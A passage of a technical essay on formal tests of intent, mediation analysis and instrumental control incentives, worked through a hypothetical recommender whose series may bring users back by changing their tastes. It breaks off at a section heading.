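Requiring the best possible value causes two problems, which Ward and colleagues illustrate with their own recommender. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot influence this, but it gets more utility from it than from anything else. It does intend to affect watching in general, so under the 2018 definition the intended outcome is the best way watching can turn out, which is for the user to be asleep. The recommender therefore counts as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and as not intending the ordinary, wide-awake watching that was its reason for choosing the content.

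Under their replacement, an agent intends an outcome in particular *settings*, each a complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables. In their example, a spy signals to enemy submarines to steer them into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the others. If the signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even if the result is welcome.

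To express this, the definition uses a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some chosen settings and leaves its ordinary equation in place in the rest. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables that includes the one in question. Each variable has its own list of settings, and the given setting is on the list for the variable in question.
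2. Some alternative policy in the reference set does at least as well as the actual policy once each variable is fixed, in its listed settings, at the value the actual policy gives it.
3. The set of variables and the lists of settings are minimal.

The minimality condition implies the theorem mentioned earlier: in the agent's own model of the world, if an agent intentionally caused an outcome, its decision actually caused that outcome. To prove this, suppose the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in one of the listed settings. Guaranteeing the outcome there would then change nothing, so the setting could be removed from the list, which means the list was not minimal. The outcome must therefore depend on the decision. This rules out the case of the sleeping user, who would have slept whatever the app showed.

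Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended variable must lie on a directed path from the decision to the agent's utility. That does not settle a dispute over redundant routes either, because Match and Shift both lie on such a path.

### Applying the test to the recommender

The next table shows the results of the guarantee test for the plain version of the recommender under different rules for combining Match and Shift. The series earns 0.9 in every row. The middle columns give the reward for the neutral item when one or both effects are guaranteed.

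| Structure | Shift guaranteed | Match guaranteed | Both guaranteed | Minimal sufficient sets | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shift; Match | Both |
| Effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The pair | Both |
| Return takes both | 0 | 0 | 1 | The pair | Both |
| Shift is a backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shift; Match | Both |
| Shift is inert | 0 | 1 | 1 | Match | Match |
| Match produces Shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shift; Match | Both |

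Most of these verdicts are reasonable. If either effect suffices, the recommender intends both, which fits Bentham's notion of indiscriminate intention. An inert Shift counts as a side effect. When Match produces Shift, Shift counts as intended, although it was not part of a cause of the return under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

The verdict in the backup row is harder to accept. In the plain version, Match always occurs and always brings the user back in the morning, so the changed tastes never bring anyone back. But if we guarantee Shift and show the neutral item, there is no morning visit, so the backup takes over and the user returns in the evening. The neutral item then earns 1, so the recommender counts as intending Shift. Oddly, it does not count as intending the evening visit, which is the only way Shift could have earned anything. Under the series there is no evening visit,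 and fixing Evening at 0 leaves the neutral item's reward unchanged. The value of having a backup could justify the verdict only if there were some chance of needing it, and here there is none.

The choice of variables matters for intent as well as for causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which lead to a job worth another 10. Studying therefore has a net value of 19. Guaranteeing only the job gives a student who doesn't study 10, while guaranteeing the grades also secures the job and gives 20. The grades are therefore a minimal sufficient set and the job belongs to no such set, so the definition implies that the student does not intend to get the job. This is clearly wrong, as Sander Beckers pointed out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring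 and assigning the first 10 units to that instead. Accomplishment and the job then form a minimal sufficient set, and the student intends both.

A recommender can have the same structure. If Match produces Shift and each is worth 0.5, guaranteeing Match makes the neutral item worth 1, while guaranteeing Shift makes it worth only 0.5. The recommender would count as intending to match tastes but not to change them, although the change provides half of its reward before the penalty. An auditor could reverse that conclusion by adding a variable for the user's enjoyment of the series and moving Match's 0.5 to it.

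The trolley problem raises the same difficulty for effects that are hard to separate. In one variant, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting a man will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit the man, but they intend his death only if the model uses a single variable for the hit and the death, rather than one for each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single variable appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Similarly, whether a recommender intends to change a user's tastes could depend on whether it represents that change separately from the user's enjoyment of the series.

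### How the verdict depends on the cost of acting

In the noisy version, guaranteeing an effect gives each user whatever the series would have given them, so the effect does not occur for everyone. Guaranteeing Shift changes the tastes of the 80% of users who are susceptible, and the neutral item then earns 0.8. It earns 0.9 if Match is guaranteed and 0.98 if both are. The penalty for recommending the series does not change these figures, but it does change the reward that the neutral item has to reach.

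| Penalty | Reward for the series | Neutral item, Shift guaranteed | Neutral item, Match guaranteed | Neutral item, both guaranteed | Minimal sufficient sets | Shift intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | The pair | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Match | No |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Shift; Match | Yes |

Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends Shift at a penalty of 0.05, does not intend it at 0.1, and intends it again at 0.2. The changes come at 0.08 and 0.18. Showing the neutral item avoids the penalty, so it is at least as good whenever the share of users it loses is no larger than the penalty. If only Match is guaranteed, the neutral item loses the 8% of users whom only Shift brings back, so it is at least as good once the penalty reaches 0.08. If only Shift is guaranteed, it loses the 18% whom only Match brings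 back, so the penalty must reach 0.18.

I can't think of any sensible notion of intent under which that pattern would be right. Slightly reducing the reward for recommending the series might reasonably make the recommender stop recommending it. But if the recommender still recommends the series to everyone, the change should not make it stop intending one of the effects, and reducing the reward further certainly should not make it intend that effect again.

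One possible response is to improve the blocking test. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls the guarantee test *additive* intent, since it gives the alternative policy effects it would otherwise lack. He also defines a *subtractive* counterpart, under which a policy intends a set of effects if the set is minimal such that fixing those effects at the values the alternative would give them leaves the actual policy doing no better than the alternative. This is the blocking test with supersets. In the plain version, only blocking both effects removes the series' advantage over the neutral item, so the pair is the minimal set and the recommender intends both. The blocking test therefore failed partly because it tested one effect at a time.

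In the noisy version at a penalty of 0.1, the recommender has subtractive intent to influence Shift but no additive intent to do so. Subtractive intent also changes with the penalty, but only at the high penalties where the result of the simple blocking test changed. The subtractive intent to influence Shift disappears at 0.8 and returns at 0.9.

The 2024 definition works setting by setting, which might seem to avoid the problem. In the noisy version, the settings are the four groups of users already described (72% get both effects, 18% only Match, 8% only Shift, and 2% neither). At a penalty of 0.1, the neutral item does at least as well as the series if the guarantees bring back at least 88% of users.

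The wording of the minimality condition allows two readings, and Shift now counts as intended on only one of them. On the first, we find a minimal set of variables and then shorten the lists of settings. Match alone can bring back 90% of users, so the pair is not minimal, and Shift drops out as it did under the 2018 definition. On the second, we minimise variables and settings together. Guaranteeing Shift for the 72% and Match for the 18% also brings back 90%, and removing either part leaves too few. On this reading, the recommender intentionally changes the tastes of the 72% at every penalty between 0 and 0.98.

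That solution fails for the 8% of users whom only Shift brings back. At a penalty of 0.1, no minimal guarantee includes them, because adding them to the 72% gives only 80%, which is too few, while the 72% and the 18% are enough without them. By this test, the recommender would intend to change the tastes of users who would have come back anyway, but not of those who came back only because their tastes had changed. The verdict on the 8% also changes six times as the penalty rises from 0 to 0.98.

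The attribution also changes if the modeller adds a fair coin toss that affects nothing. The toss splits each kind of user into two equal groups, so a guarantee can now cover the 72%, half of the 18%, and all of the 8%. These total 89%, and removing any group leaves too few, so the recommender now intends Shift for the 8% as well.

The calculations below use the variables-first reading. Ward and colleagues reason in that order when they prove that an agent which intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense also intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes. On this reading, too, an irrelevant coin toss cannot affect whether the recommender intends Shift at all, but the instability between 0.08 and 0.18 remains.

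### How the verdict depends on the reference policy

So far the recommender's only alternative to the series has been the neutral item. Suppose it could also show a documentary (action *b*) that suits the user as well as the series does, costs the same to recommend, and does not change the user's tastes.

In the plain version, *b* earns 0.9, the same as the series. Step 3 of the 2018 definition requires only that the alternative be *at least as good*, and *b* meets this requirement without any effect being guaranteed. The empty set is therefore sufficient, so no larger set can be minimal, and the recommender intends no effect relative to *b*, not even the user's return. Carey makes explicit a condition that he takes to be implicit in the earlier definitions, that the reference policy must be strictly worse than the actual one. This condition explicitly excludes ties, so there is still no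 intent relative to *b*. That seems right if the question is why the recommender chose the series rather than the documentary, since the reward favours neither. If the recommender still always picks the series, something other than the reward must explain it.

In the noisy version, *b* brings back 90% of users and the series brings back 98%. Guaranteeing Match doesn't change the rate for *b*, because *b* already produces Match. Guaranteeing Shift raises its rate to 98%, the same as the series. So relative to *b*, the recommender intends Shift and not Match, which is the reverse of the result relative to the neutral item at a penalty of 0.1. The penalty cancels out of this comparison, so its size doesn't affect the result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the users whose tastes the recommender intentionally changes are the 8% whom only Shift brings back, as one would expect.

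If the reference set contains both alternatives, the three definitions combine the comparisons differently. The 2018 definition uses whichever alternative does best under the guarantee. The 2024 definition requires that *some* alternative meet the conditions, assuming minimality concerns that same alternative. Carey's definition requires intent relative to *every* alternative.

| Effects intended | Neutral item only | *b* only | Both, 2018 definition | Both, 2024 definition | Both, Carey's additive intent |
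|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | Match, Shift | None | None | Match, Shift | None |
| Noisy version, penalty 0.1 | Match | Shift | Match, Shift | Match, Shift | Neither Match nor Shift |

In the last cell the recommender still intends the user's return, because guaranteeing the return makes either alternative good enough.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner knew that the reference set could decide the outcome, and they give several examples. In one, a man chooses between two jobs that pay the same. The first will impress his girlfriend, the second will please his parents, and he takes the first. If we compare the first job with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If everyone expected him to take the second job and we compare the first with the second, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money anyway. The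 noisy recommender compared with *b* is nearly the same case, with Match in place of earning the money and Shift in place of impressing the girlfriend.

Their charity example shows that including every alternative can go wrong. Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He picks the first programme, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, which is enough to make him switch. If four clinics were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 and doing nothing would be worth 4, so he would stay with the first. Daniel therefore counts as intending to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares about both equally. If doing nothing is the only alternative, he counts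 as intending both, because doing nothing would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed and 9 with both, and only 9 exceeds the 8 he gets from the first programme.

A third example counts against always using the default action as the reference. Someone can either save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or save George and keep the shoes clean, and chooses to save George. Compared with doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. The intention to spare the shoes shows up only if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, the more admirable option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing alternatives that are appropriate from various points of view, such as the cheapest action and the one that is best for society.

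For a recommender, *b* is the obvious candidate for the socially better option, and I think it is also the more useful comparison in a dispute about Shift. Comparing the series with the neutral item mixes the reasons for bringing the user back at all with the reasons for doing it in a way that changes tastes. People who worry about manipulation mostly care about the change in tastes. But using *b* requires an alternative that matches tastes equally well without changing them, and the platform's catalogue may not contain one.

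### The objection that the test finds too much intent

In the plain version, Shift counts as intended because the series produces it and it would bring the user back on its own. Both are facts about the user. If there were a third sufficient effect, say that the series gives users something to discuss with friends on the platform, the recommender would count as intending that too. It would also count as intending every link in each chain, down to the server log entry that records the visit. For any of these effects to count, the modeller only has to write it down. Under this test, all three networks that learned to recommend the series in different ways would count as intending Shift, even the one that just puts the series at the top.

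The standard reply is that the model must be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intent relative to what the agent believes and values, and Carey's definition also uses a model of the agent's beliefs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the 2018 definition to settings with several agents, says in a footnote that it arguably only makes sense to judge an agent's intent relative to its own beliefs.

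Ward and colleagues illustrate the point with an old example about a man named Louis. He is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In a model of the actual world, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are the same event, which Louis wanted. But Louis's own model treats them as separate events, and he did not want to kill a pedestrian. So he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running him over.

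Applying the reply to the recommender removes most of the excess intentions. Suppose that, in the recommender's model, changed tastes don't affect whether users return. In that model, guaranteeing Shift leaves the neutral item at 0, while guaranteeing Match raises it to 1, so the recommender intends only Match. A recommender that wrongly believed that changed tastes bring users back could intend Shift even if Shift had no effect on whether they returned. For blame, however, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are willing to replace the agent's beliefs with the ones it ought to have had, as with a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely. An operator who should have known that the series changes tastes might deserve blame for the change even though the recommender did not intend it.

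The reply leaves a narrower problem. Suppose one part of a network predicts how programmes change tastes, and the network uses that prediction only to forecast next month's traffic. Another part chooses the programmes, purely by their fit with the user's history. The network as a whole represents both routes correctly. The definitions then count Shift as intended, because they assume that the agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its model. Yet scrambling the predictions about tastes would not change any recommendation. Davidson's distinction applies again, since the network has the information that would make Shift a reason but does not act on it. To get the right answer, "the agent's own model" has to mean the part of the network's knowledge that affects its choice, and the definitions give no method for finding that part.

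These definitions also need a lot of detail from whatever model one finds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* objects that their 2018 definition needs utilities even for impossible combinations of events, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The engineers' reward function may be easy to evaluate in such cases, but a network that has only seen tastes change after it showed the series may have learned nothing definite about a user whose tastes changed without the series. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition looks at whether the agent changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed, so no one has to read off the network's beliefs or utilities. Someone must still create a user whose tastes changed without the series, or a convincing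 imitation, and show them to the network.

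## Measuring how much of the reward runs through each route

A user whose tastes changed without the series would also help to measure how much of the reward Shift can earn. The tests of cause and intent give only yes-or-no answers, and some of those answers changed with the penalty even though users' behavior did not. Statisticians and epidemiologists use mediation analysis to divide an action's effect among the routes that carry it. For the recommender, this analysis gives an amount for each route, but when routes are redundant it gives two amounts for each, which can be as far apart as 1 and 0.

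### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The *total effect* of an action is the average outcome under that action minus the average outcome under a baseline action. In the noisy version, 98% of users return after the series and none return after the neutral item, so the total effect of the series on returning is 0.98. The penalty is the same for every user, so we can leave it out.

A variable that lies on a route from the action to the outcome is a *mediator*. Measuring the effect that bypasses a mediator requires holding the mediator fixed, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes two ways to do this. Fixing the mediator at one chosen value for everybody gives a *controlled* direct effect. Fixing it for each person at the value it would have had under the baseline gives a *natural* direct effect. Pearl's example is a patient who takes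 aspirin only when treated. The treatment helps this patient only in combination with aspirin, so it has no natural direct effect, because the patient would take no aspirin if untreated. Fixing the aspirin at a positive dose gives a controlled direct effect.

Let *Z*(*x*) be the value the mediator takes under action *x*, let *x\** be the baseline action, and let E be the average over users. Then:

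- Total effect = E[*Y*(*x*)] − E[*Y*(*x\**)]
- Natural direct effect = E[*Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x\**))] − E[*Y*(*x\**)]
- Natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(*x\**, *Z*(*x*))] − E[*Y*(*x\**)]

With Shift as the mediator, the direct effect is the effect through Match, the only route that bypasses Shift. If we show the series but leave tastes as they would be under the neutral item, 90% of users return, so the natural direct effect is 0.90. If we show the neutral item but change tastes as the series would have changed them, 80% return, so the natural indirect effect is 0.80. The two effects add up to 1.70, but the total effect is 0.98.

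Pearl extends the idea to any selection of routes. The analyst picks some of the arrows in the graph and lets the effects of the new action pass only along those. Every other arrow transmits the value its input would have had under the baseline. The *path-specific effect* is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

Switching off a path can have a different effect from fixing a variable. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who removes a drug's tendency to cause headaches. Patients would still get headaches for other reasons, whereas setting headaches to zero would eliminate those too. Similarly, some real users' tastes drift whatever they watch. Setting Shift to 0 would stop that drift, but switching off the path from the series to Shift would not. The two interventions have the same effect in the running example only because the neutral item never changes anyone's tastes.

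### Switching a route on and switching it off

The next table gives the share of users who return when each effect occurs as it would under one item or the other.

| | Shift as under the neutral item | Shift as under the series |
|---|---|---|
| Match as under the neutral item | 0 | 0.80 |
| Match as under the series | 0.90 | 0.98 |

One way to measure Shift's contribution is to switch it on with both routes off, which raises the share from 0 to 0.80. This increase is the *pure* indirect effect, which is the same as Pearl's natural indirect effect. Another way is to switch Shift off with both routes on, which lowers the share from 0.98 to 0.90, giving a *total* indirect effect of 0.08. For Match, the pure effect is 0.90 and the total effect is 0.18.

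Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit this distinction to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland. They show that the total effect equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect (here 0.90 + 0.08), and also equals the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect (here 0.18 + 0.80). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) extends the pure and total versions to effects along any chosen set of routes.

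The pure effect measures how often Shift is sufficient, and Shift alone would bring back 80% of users. The total effect measures how often it is necessary, which is the 8% of users who came back but would not have without Shift. In the plain version, Shift's pure effect is 1 and its total effect is 0.

The earlier blocking test's result changed at penalties equal to the two pure effects, and the guarantee test's result changed at penalties equal to the two total effects. The effects are the same at every penalty, so they describe the routes more reliably than either test does.

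### The interaction between the routes

The gap between 0.80 and 0.08 comes from users who get both effects. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* restates VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which isolates these users' contribution. The decomposition requires a reference level for the mediator, which here is "tastes unchanged".

| Component | Meaning for the recommender | Noisy | Plain |
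|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | What the series does with tastes held unchanged | 0.90 | 1 |
| Reference interaction | How the series' effect differs for users whose tastes would have changed anyway | 0 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | How the series' effect differs because the series changed tastes | −0.72 | −1 |
| Pure indirect effect | What the changed tastes do without the series | 0.80 | 1 |
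| Total effect | | 0.98 | 1 |

The mediated interaction is easiest to follow for a single user. Let *Y*(*a*, *m*) be 1 if the user would return after seeing the series and 0 if not, where *m* is 1 if the user's tastes are changed and 0 if they are unchanged. Define *Y*(*n*, *m*) the same way for the neutral item *n*. For anyone whose tastes the series changes, the interaction is *Y*(*a*, 1) − *Y*(*a*, 0) − *Y*(*n*, 1) + *Y*(*n*, 0). A user who gets both effects would return in every case except after the neutral item with unchanged tastes, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For a user who gets only Shift, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. Since 72% of users get both effects, the average is −0.72.

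The pure effects of Match and Shift both count the same 72% of users, and the interaction removes the double counting. Subtracting this overlap of 0.72 from Shift's pure effect of 0.80 leaves 0.08, and subtracting it from Match's 0.90 leaves 0.18. The share of the effect that runs through changed tastes can therefore be correctly given as either 82% (0.80 out of 0.98) or 8% (0.08 out of 0.98), depending on whether Shift or Match gets credit for the users who had both reasons to return. In the plain version, every user had both reasons, so the share is either 100% or 0%.

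The sign of the interaction shows how the routes combine. The next table shows the same calculation for the other structures, assuming that both effects always occur and leaving out the penalty.

| Structure | Shift's pure effect | Shift's total effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Return takes both | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Shift is a backup | 1 | 0 | −1 |
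| Shift is inert | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who reported only the total effect would conclude that a redundant Shift does nothing, and one who reported only the pure effect would conclude the same about a Shift that is necessary for the return. Reporting both lets the auditor distinguish an inert effect from a redundant one, but not a backup route from a redundant route.

The ambiguity disappears if the baseline already includes the other route. If the baseline is the documentary *b*, and it suits exactly the users whom the series suits, then match is the same under both items and there is only one route to switch. Shift's pure and total effects are then both 0.08, or 0 in the plain version. This single answer is narrower, because it covers only what changing tastes adds once the user already has something they like.

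### When data can recover the split

All of these figures come from known equations. For an operator who has only data, the most basic obstacle is that some of the necessary users may not exist. Shift's pure effect depends on how often people return if their tastes changed but they saw the neutral item, and no log contains such people. The total effect depends on people who saw the series and kept their old tastes, who make up 20% of the series' audience in the noisy version. If the operator could measure tastes, the log would show that 90% of them returned, which gives the total effect of 0.08. Ordinary records can therefore show how necessary Shift was, but not how sufficient it was.

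A subtler obstacle is that natural effects concern what a user would do after one item if a mediator took the value it would have had after the other. Nobody can observe both conditions for the same person, because once someone has been shown the series for the first time, we can't find out how they would have been without it. Researchers usually assume that how a person would respond at a given level of the mediator is independent of the level they would have had after the other item, perhaps after adjusting for background characteristics. Robins and colleagues call this a *cross-world* assumption.

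Their example of how it can fail concerns river blindness. In a hypothetical trial, researchers give the drug ivermectin at random and provide a clinic that can treat a harmful side effect. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin, and there is no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to take any medicine, which affects who takes ivermectin outside the trial and who accepts the clinic's treatment inside it. Neither group on its own shows a hidden common cause of taking ivermectin and losing sight. But the people who would have chosen ivermectin outside the trial would also benefit most from the clinic inside it. Researchers therefore cannot work out from the data what the clinic would achieve if people kept choosing ivermectin for themselves.

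Robins and colleagues offer two ways forward. One is to drop the assumption and calculate the range of effects the data allow. They give formulas for this when the mediator and outcome are both binary. The other is to imagine splitting the action into components that each drive one route, so that a future trial could assign them separately. The documentary *b* is close to one such component of the series, since it produces Match without Shift. The missing component is an item that changes the same users' tastes as the series does without suiting them.

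### When Match lies on both routes

Splitting the action does not help if Match produces Shift, because Match then leads to Return both directly and through Shift. To isolate the route through Shift, Match must take its value under the series where it affects Shift, but its value under the neutral item where it affects Return directly. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. They prove that no combination of experiments on the model's variables can determine the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but that experiments can determine it if there is none and the exogenous variables are independent of one another.

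The missing information is how each user would respond to both items. This doesn't matter in the original example, because the neutral item pleases nobody. Suppose instead that it pleases 10% of users while the series still pleases 90%, and that enjoying either item changes the tastes of 80% of the people who enjoy it. An experiment can confirm all these percentages, but not whether the 10% who enjoy the neutral item would also enjoy the series or are exactly the 10% who would not.

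The route through Shift brings back additional users only if they would enjoy the series, would not enjoy the neutral item, and are susceptible to a change in tastes. If everyone who enjoys the neutral item would also enjoy the series, 80% of users meet the first two conditions, and Shift's pure effect is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If nobody would enjoy both, 90% meet them, and the effect is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No experiment could distinguish these two cases. The range is narrow here, but if half of users enjoyed each item, it would run from 0 to 0.40.

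Getting a single figure requires an assumption about the overlap. If liking one item is independent of liking the other, 81% of users like only the series, and the effect is 0.648. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, prefer to treat the relation between a person's two responses as unknown and recalculate the effects over its whole range. Avin and colleagues mention that a linear model also permits the split, but such a model has no interactions, so using one for the recommender would assume away the redundancy that made the question hard.

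A simulator avoids the problem because its programmer can run the same simulated user twice, with the same random draws, and record the response to each item. This shows how many simulated users like both items, but the overlap among real users may differ. Two simulators could match the results of every experiment on real users and still give 0.64 and 0.72 for Shift's effect. A simulator's figure is therefore exact for the simulated users, but its accuracy for real users depends on the programmer's assumption about who likes both items.

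### Averaging over the routes

Each additional mediator multiplies the number of ways to split a total effect. Daniel and colleagues count six ways to split it among a direct route and two mediators that do not affect each other, and 24 if one mediator affects the other. For the recommender, the six ways correspond to the possible orders of switching on Match, Shift and the penalty. Because the penalty interacts with neither Match nor Shift, these orders produce only two distinct splits. Switching on Match first assigns 0.90 to Match and 0.08 to Shift, whereas switching on Shift first assigns 0.80 to Shift and 0.18 to Match.

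Averaging over the orders gives 0.54 for Match and 0.44 for Shift, which are the Shapley values calculated earlier. Daniel and colleagues suggest a similar average as a summary, and advise reporting how much the individual figures vary around it. The variation hardly matters in their data on 1,275 Russian men, where the interactions were weak. They estimate that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg, and that the part carried by a liver enzyme alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg, depending on the version of the effect.

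For redundant routes, the average hides most of what an auditor would want to know. Shift's average of 0.44 is far from both measures of its effect, 0.80 and 0.08. In the plain version, the average is 0.5 whether either effect suffices, the effects add up, or the return requires both. Reporting the variation would distinguish the additive case, which has none, but the other two would still look the same. It is better to report the pure and total effects, which takes only one more number than reporting the average alone.

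### Effects that build up over many decisions

Real recommenders make many recommendations to the same person, and this can create a recanting witness even if each recommendation produces Match and Shift separately. An early recommendation might make someone use the service more, which brings in later rewards directly and also exposes them to more programmes that change their tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses path-specific effects to train agents, and concludes that experiments cannot identify the effects it needs beyond a single time step. It points out that a simulator can supply the missing assumption.

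Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect of one action in a longer sequence into parts. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. They attribute 37.4 percentage points of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 to changes in the patient's condition.

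Those two figures add up to the total because the 0.374 is a pure effect, found by changing only the later decisions, while the 0.446 is a total effect, found by removing the influence on the patient's condition while keeping the changed decisions. The 0.446 therefore includes any interaction between the two routes. It would be equally legitimate to use the total effect for the later decisions and the pure effect for the patient's condition, but the shares would differ unless the interaction was zero. The paper reports a case in which the two pure effects do not add up to the total.

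Such calculations also depend on an assumption about what would have happened in the same case under another action. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that chance affects outcomes in a consistent order. Applied to the recommender in which Match produces Shift, this would mean that anyone who likes the neutral item would also like the series, giving an effect of 0.64. Li and colleagues assume that chance operates independently in each combination of situation and action, which would give 0.648. They note that any decision process of the kind they study can be modelled this way without changing its optimal policy. The assumption is therefore harmless for training agents, but it would matter in an audit of how many real users could have returned because their tastes changed. That number depends on which users would have liked both items, and no experiment on them can check this.

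## What the training objective rewards, and what changes when one route is removed

Training adjusts the network toward whatever earned more reward, regardless of which users would have liked both items. People who want to predict what a recommender will learn therefore often study its reward first. If changing tastes raises the reward, training should push the network toward changing tastes. Researchers have made this idea precise and used it to design objectives that leave a route out. But when routes are redundant, a recommender can change everyone's tastes without having an incentive to do so, and removing a route from the objective can leave the trained network exactly as it was.

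### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has one on a variable if its influence on that variable makes a difference to its utility. The test has four steps:

1. Take an optimal policy and compute its expected utility.
2. Work out what value the variable would have had under some other action.
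3. Give the variable that value, leave the optimal action in place for everything else, and recompute the expected utility.
4. The agent has an incentive on the variable if the two results differ for every optimal policy.

In symbols, the condition is E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]. Here *X*(*d*) is the value of the variable *X* under the alternative action *d*, and *U*(*X*(*d*)) is the utility when only *X* is set to that value. *U*(*X*(*d*)) is a *nested counterfactual* because it puts the result of one hypothetical into another.

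For the recommender, the optimal action is the series and the alternative is the neutral item. Steps 2 and 3 then amount to blocking an effect. Under the single-variable definition, the recommender has no incentive on Shift or Match, because blocking either one alone leaves the reward unchanged. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables. Under that version, the recommender does have an incentive on the pair, because setting both effects to 0 lowers the reward to −0.1.

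In the noisy version, the losses from blocking count as incentives of 0.08 for Shift and 0.18 for Match. They did not count under the blocking test because neither changed the choice of item, but an incentive requires only a change in reward.

Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive on a variable corresponds to a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through that variable. That effect takes the optimal action, here the series, as its baseline, while the mediation analysis above used the neutral item. With the series as the baseline, Shift's effect is 0.08 (its total indirect effect) instead of 0.80 (its pure indirect effect). The incentive therefore measures how often Shift is necessary for the reward, not how often it would be sufficient.

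The baseline also means that an agent can have an incentive on a variable it doesn't change. In the noisy version, a penalty of 1 on the series makes the neutral item optimal. The neutral item earns 0, but it would earn 0.80 if tastes changed as they do under the series. The incentive on Shift is therefore 0.80, ten times its earlier value, even though the recommender no longer changes anyone's tastes.

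The plain version has no incentive on Shift, but any chance of Match failing would create one. If Match occurs with probability *p* and Shift independently with probability *q*, the incentive on Shift is *q*(1 − *p*) as long as the series is optimal. With *q* at 0.8 and Match failing for one user in a thousand, the incentive would be 0.0008. An auditor who reported only that an incentive existed would not distinguish 0.0008 from 0.08.

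### What the graph can rule out

One can sometimes rule out an incentive from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph *admits* an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the utility, so the two results in step 4 must be equal. For the converse, they construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's influence reaches the utility undiminished.

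A graph admits an incentive if some set of equations with that graph produces one, but the actual equations may not. The recommender's graph admits incentives on both Match and Shift, yet in the plain version neither variable has one on its own. Carey says that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits one. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

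### Incentives and intent can disagree

The guarantee test has the same graphical criterion, but it can give the opposite result in a particular model. The next table compares the two tests at a penalty of 0.1, with the neutral item as the only alternative.

| Effect | Incentive, plain | Intended, plain | Incentive, noisy | Intended, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | None | Yes | 0.08 | No |
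| Match | None | Yes | 0.18 | Yes |

The two tests give opposite verdicts on Shift in both versions. The guarantee test depends on how much Shift achieves without the series' other effects, whereas the incentive depends on how much the series loses without Shift. The tests agree when the documentary *b* replaces the neutral item, because *b* already supplies Match and only one route remains in question. Both are then negative for Shift in the plain version and positive in the noisy one.

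Carey compares the definitions algebraically and finds that subtractive intent, his version of the blocking test with supersets, is closer to an incentive than additive intent is. Subtractive intent and incentives both depend on what the optimal policy loses when an effect is blocked. Any change in utility is enough for an incentive, but subtractive intent requires the loss to eliminate the policy's advantage over the alternative. Incentives also depend on how users actually behave, not on what the agent believes, so a recommender that intends Shift because of a false belief may have no incentive on it.

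The definition of an incentive on a set has no minimality condition. If Shift is inert, the pair still has an incentive because it includes Match. An auditor who finds an incentive on the pair has to check Match and Shift separately before concluding that Shift contributes anything.

### Taking a route out of the objective

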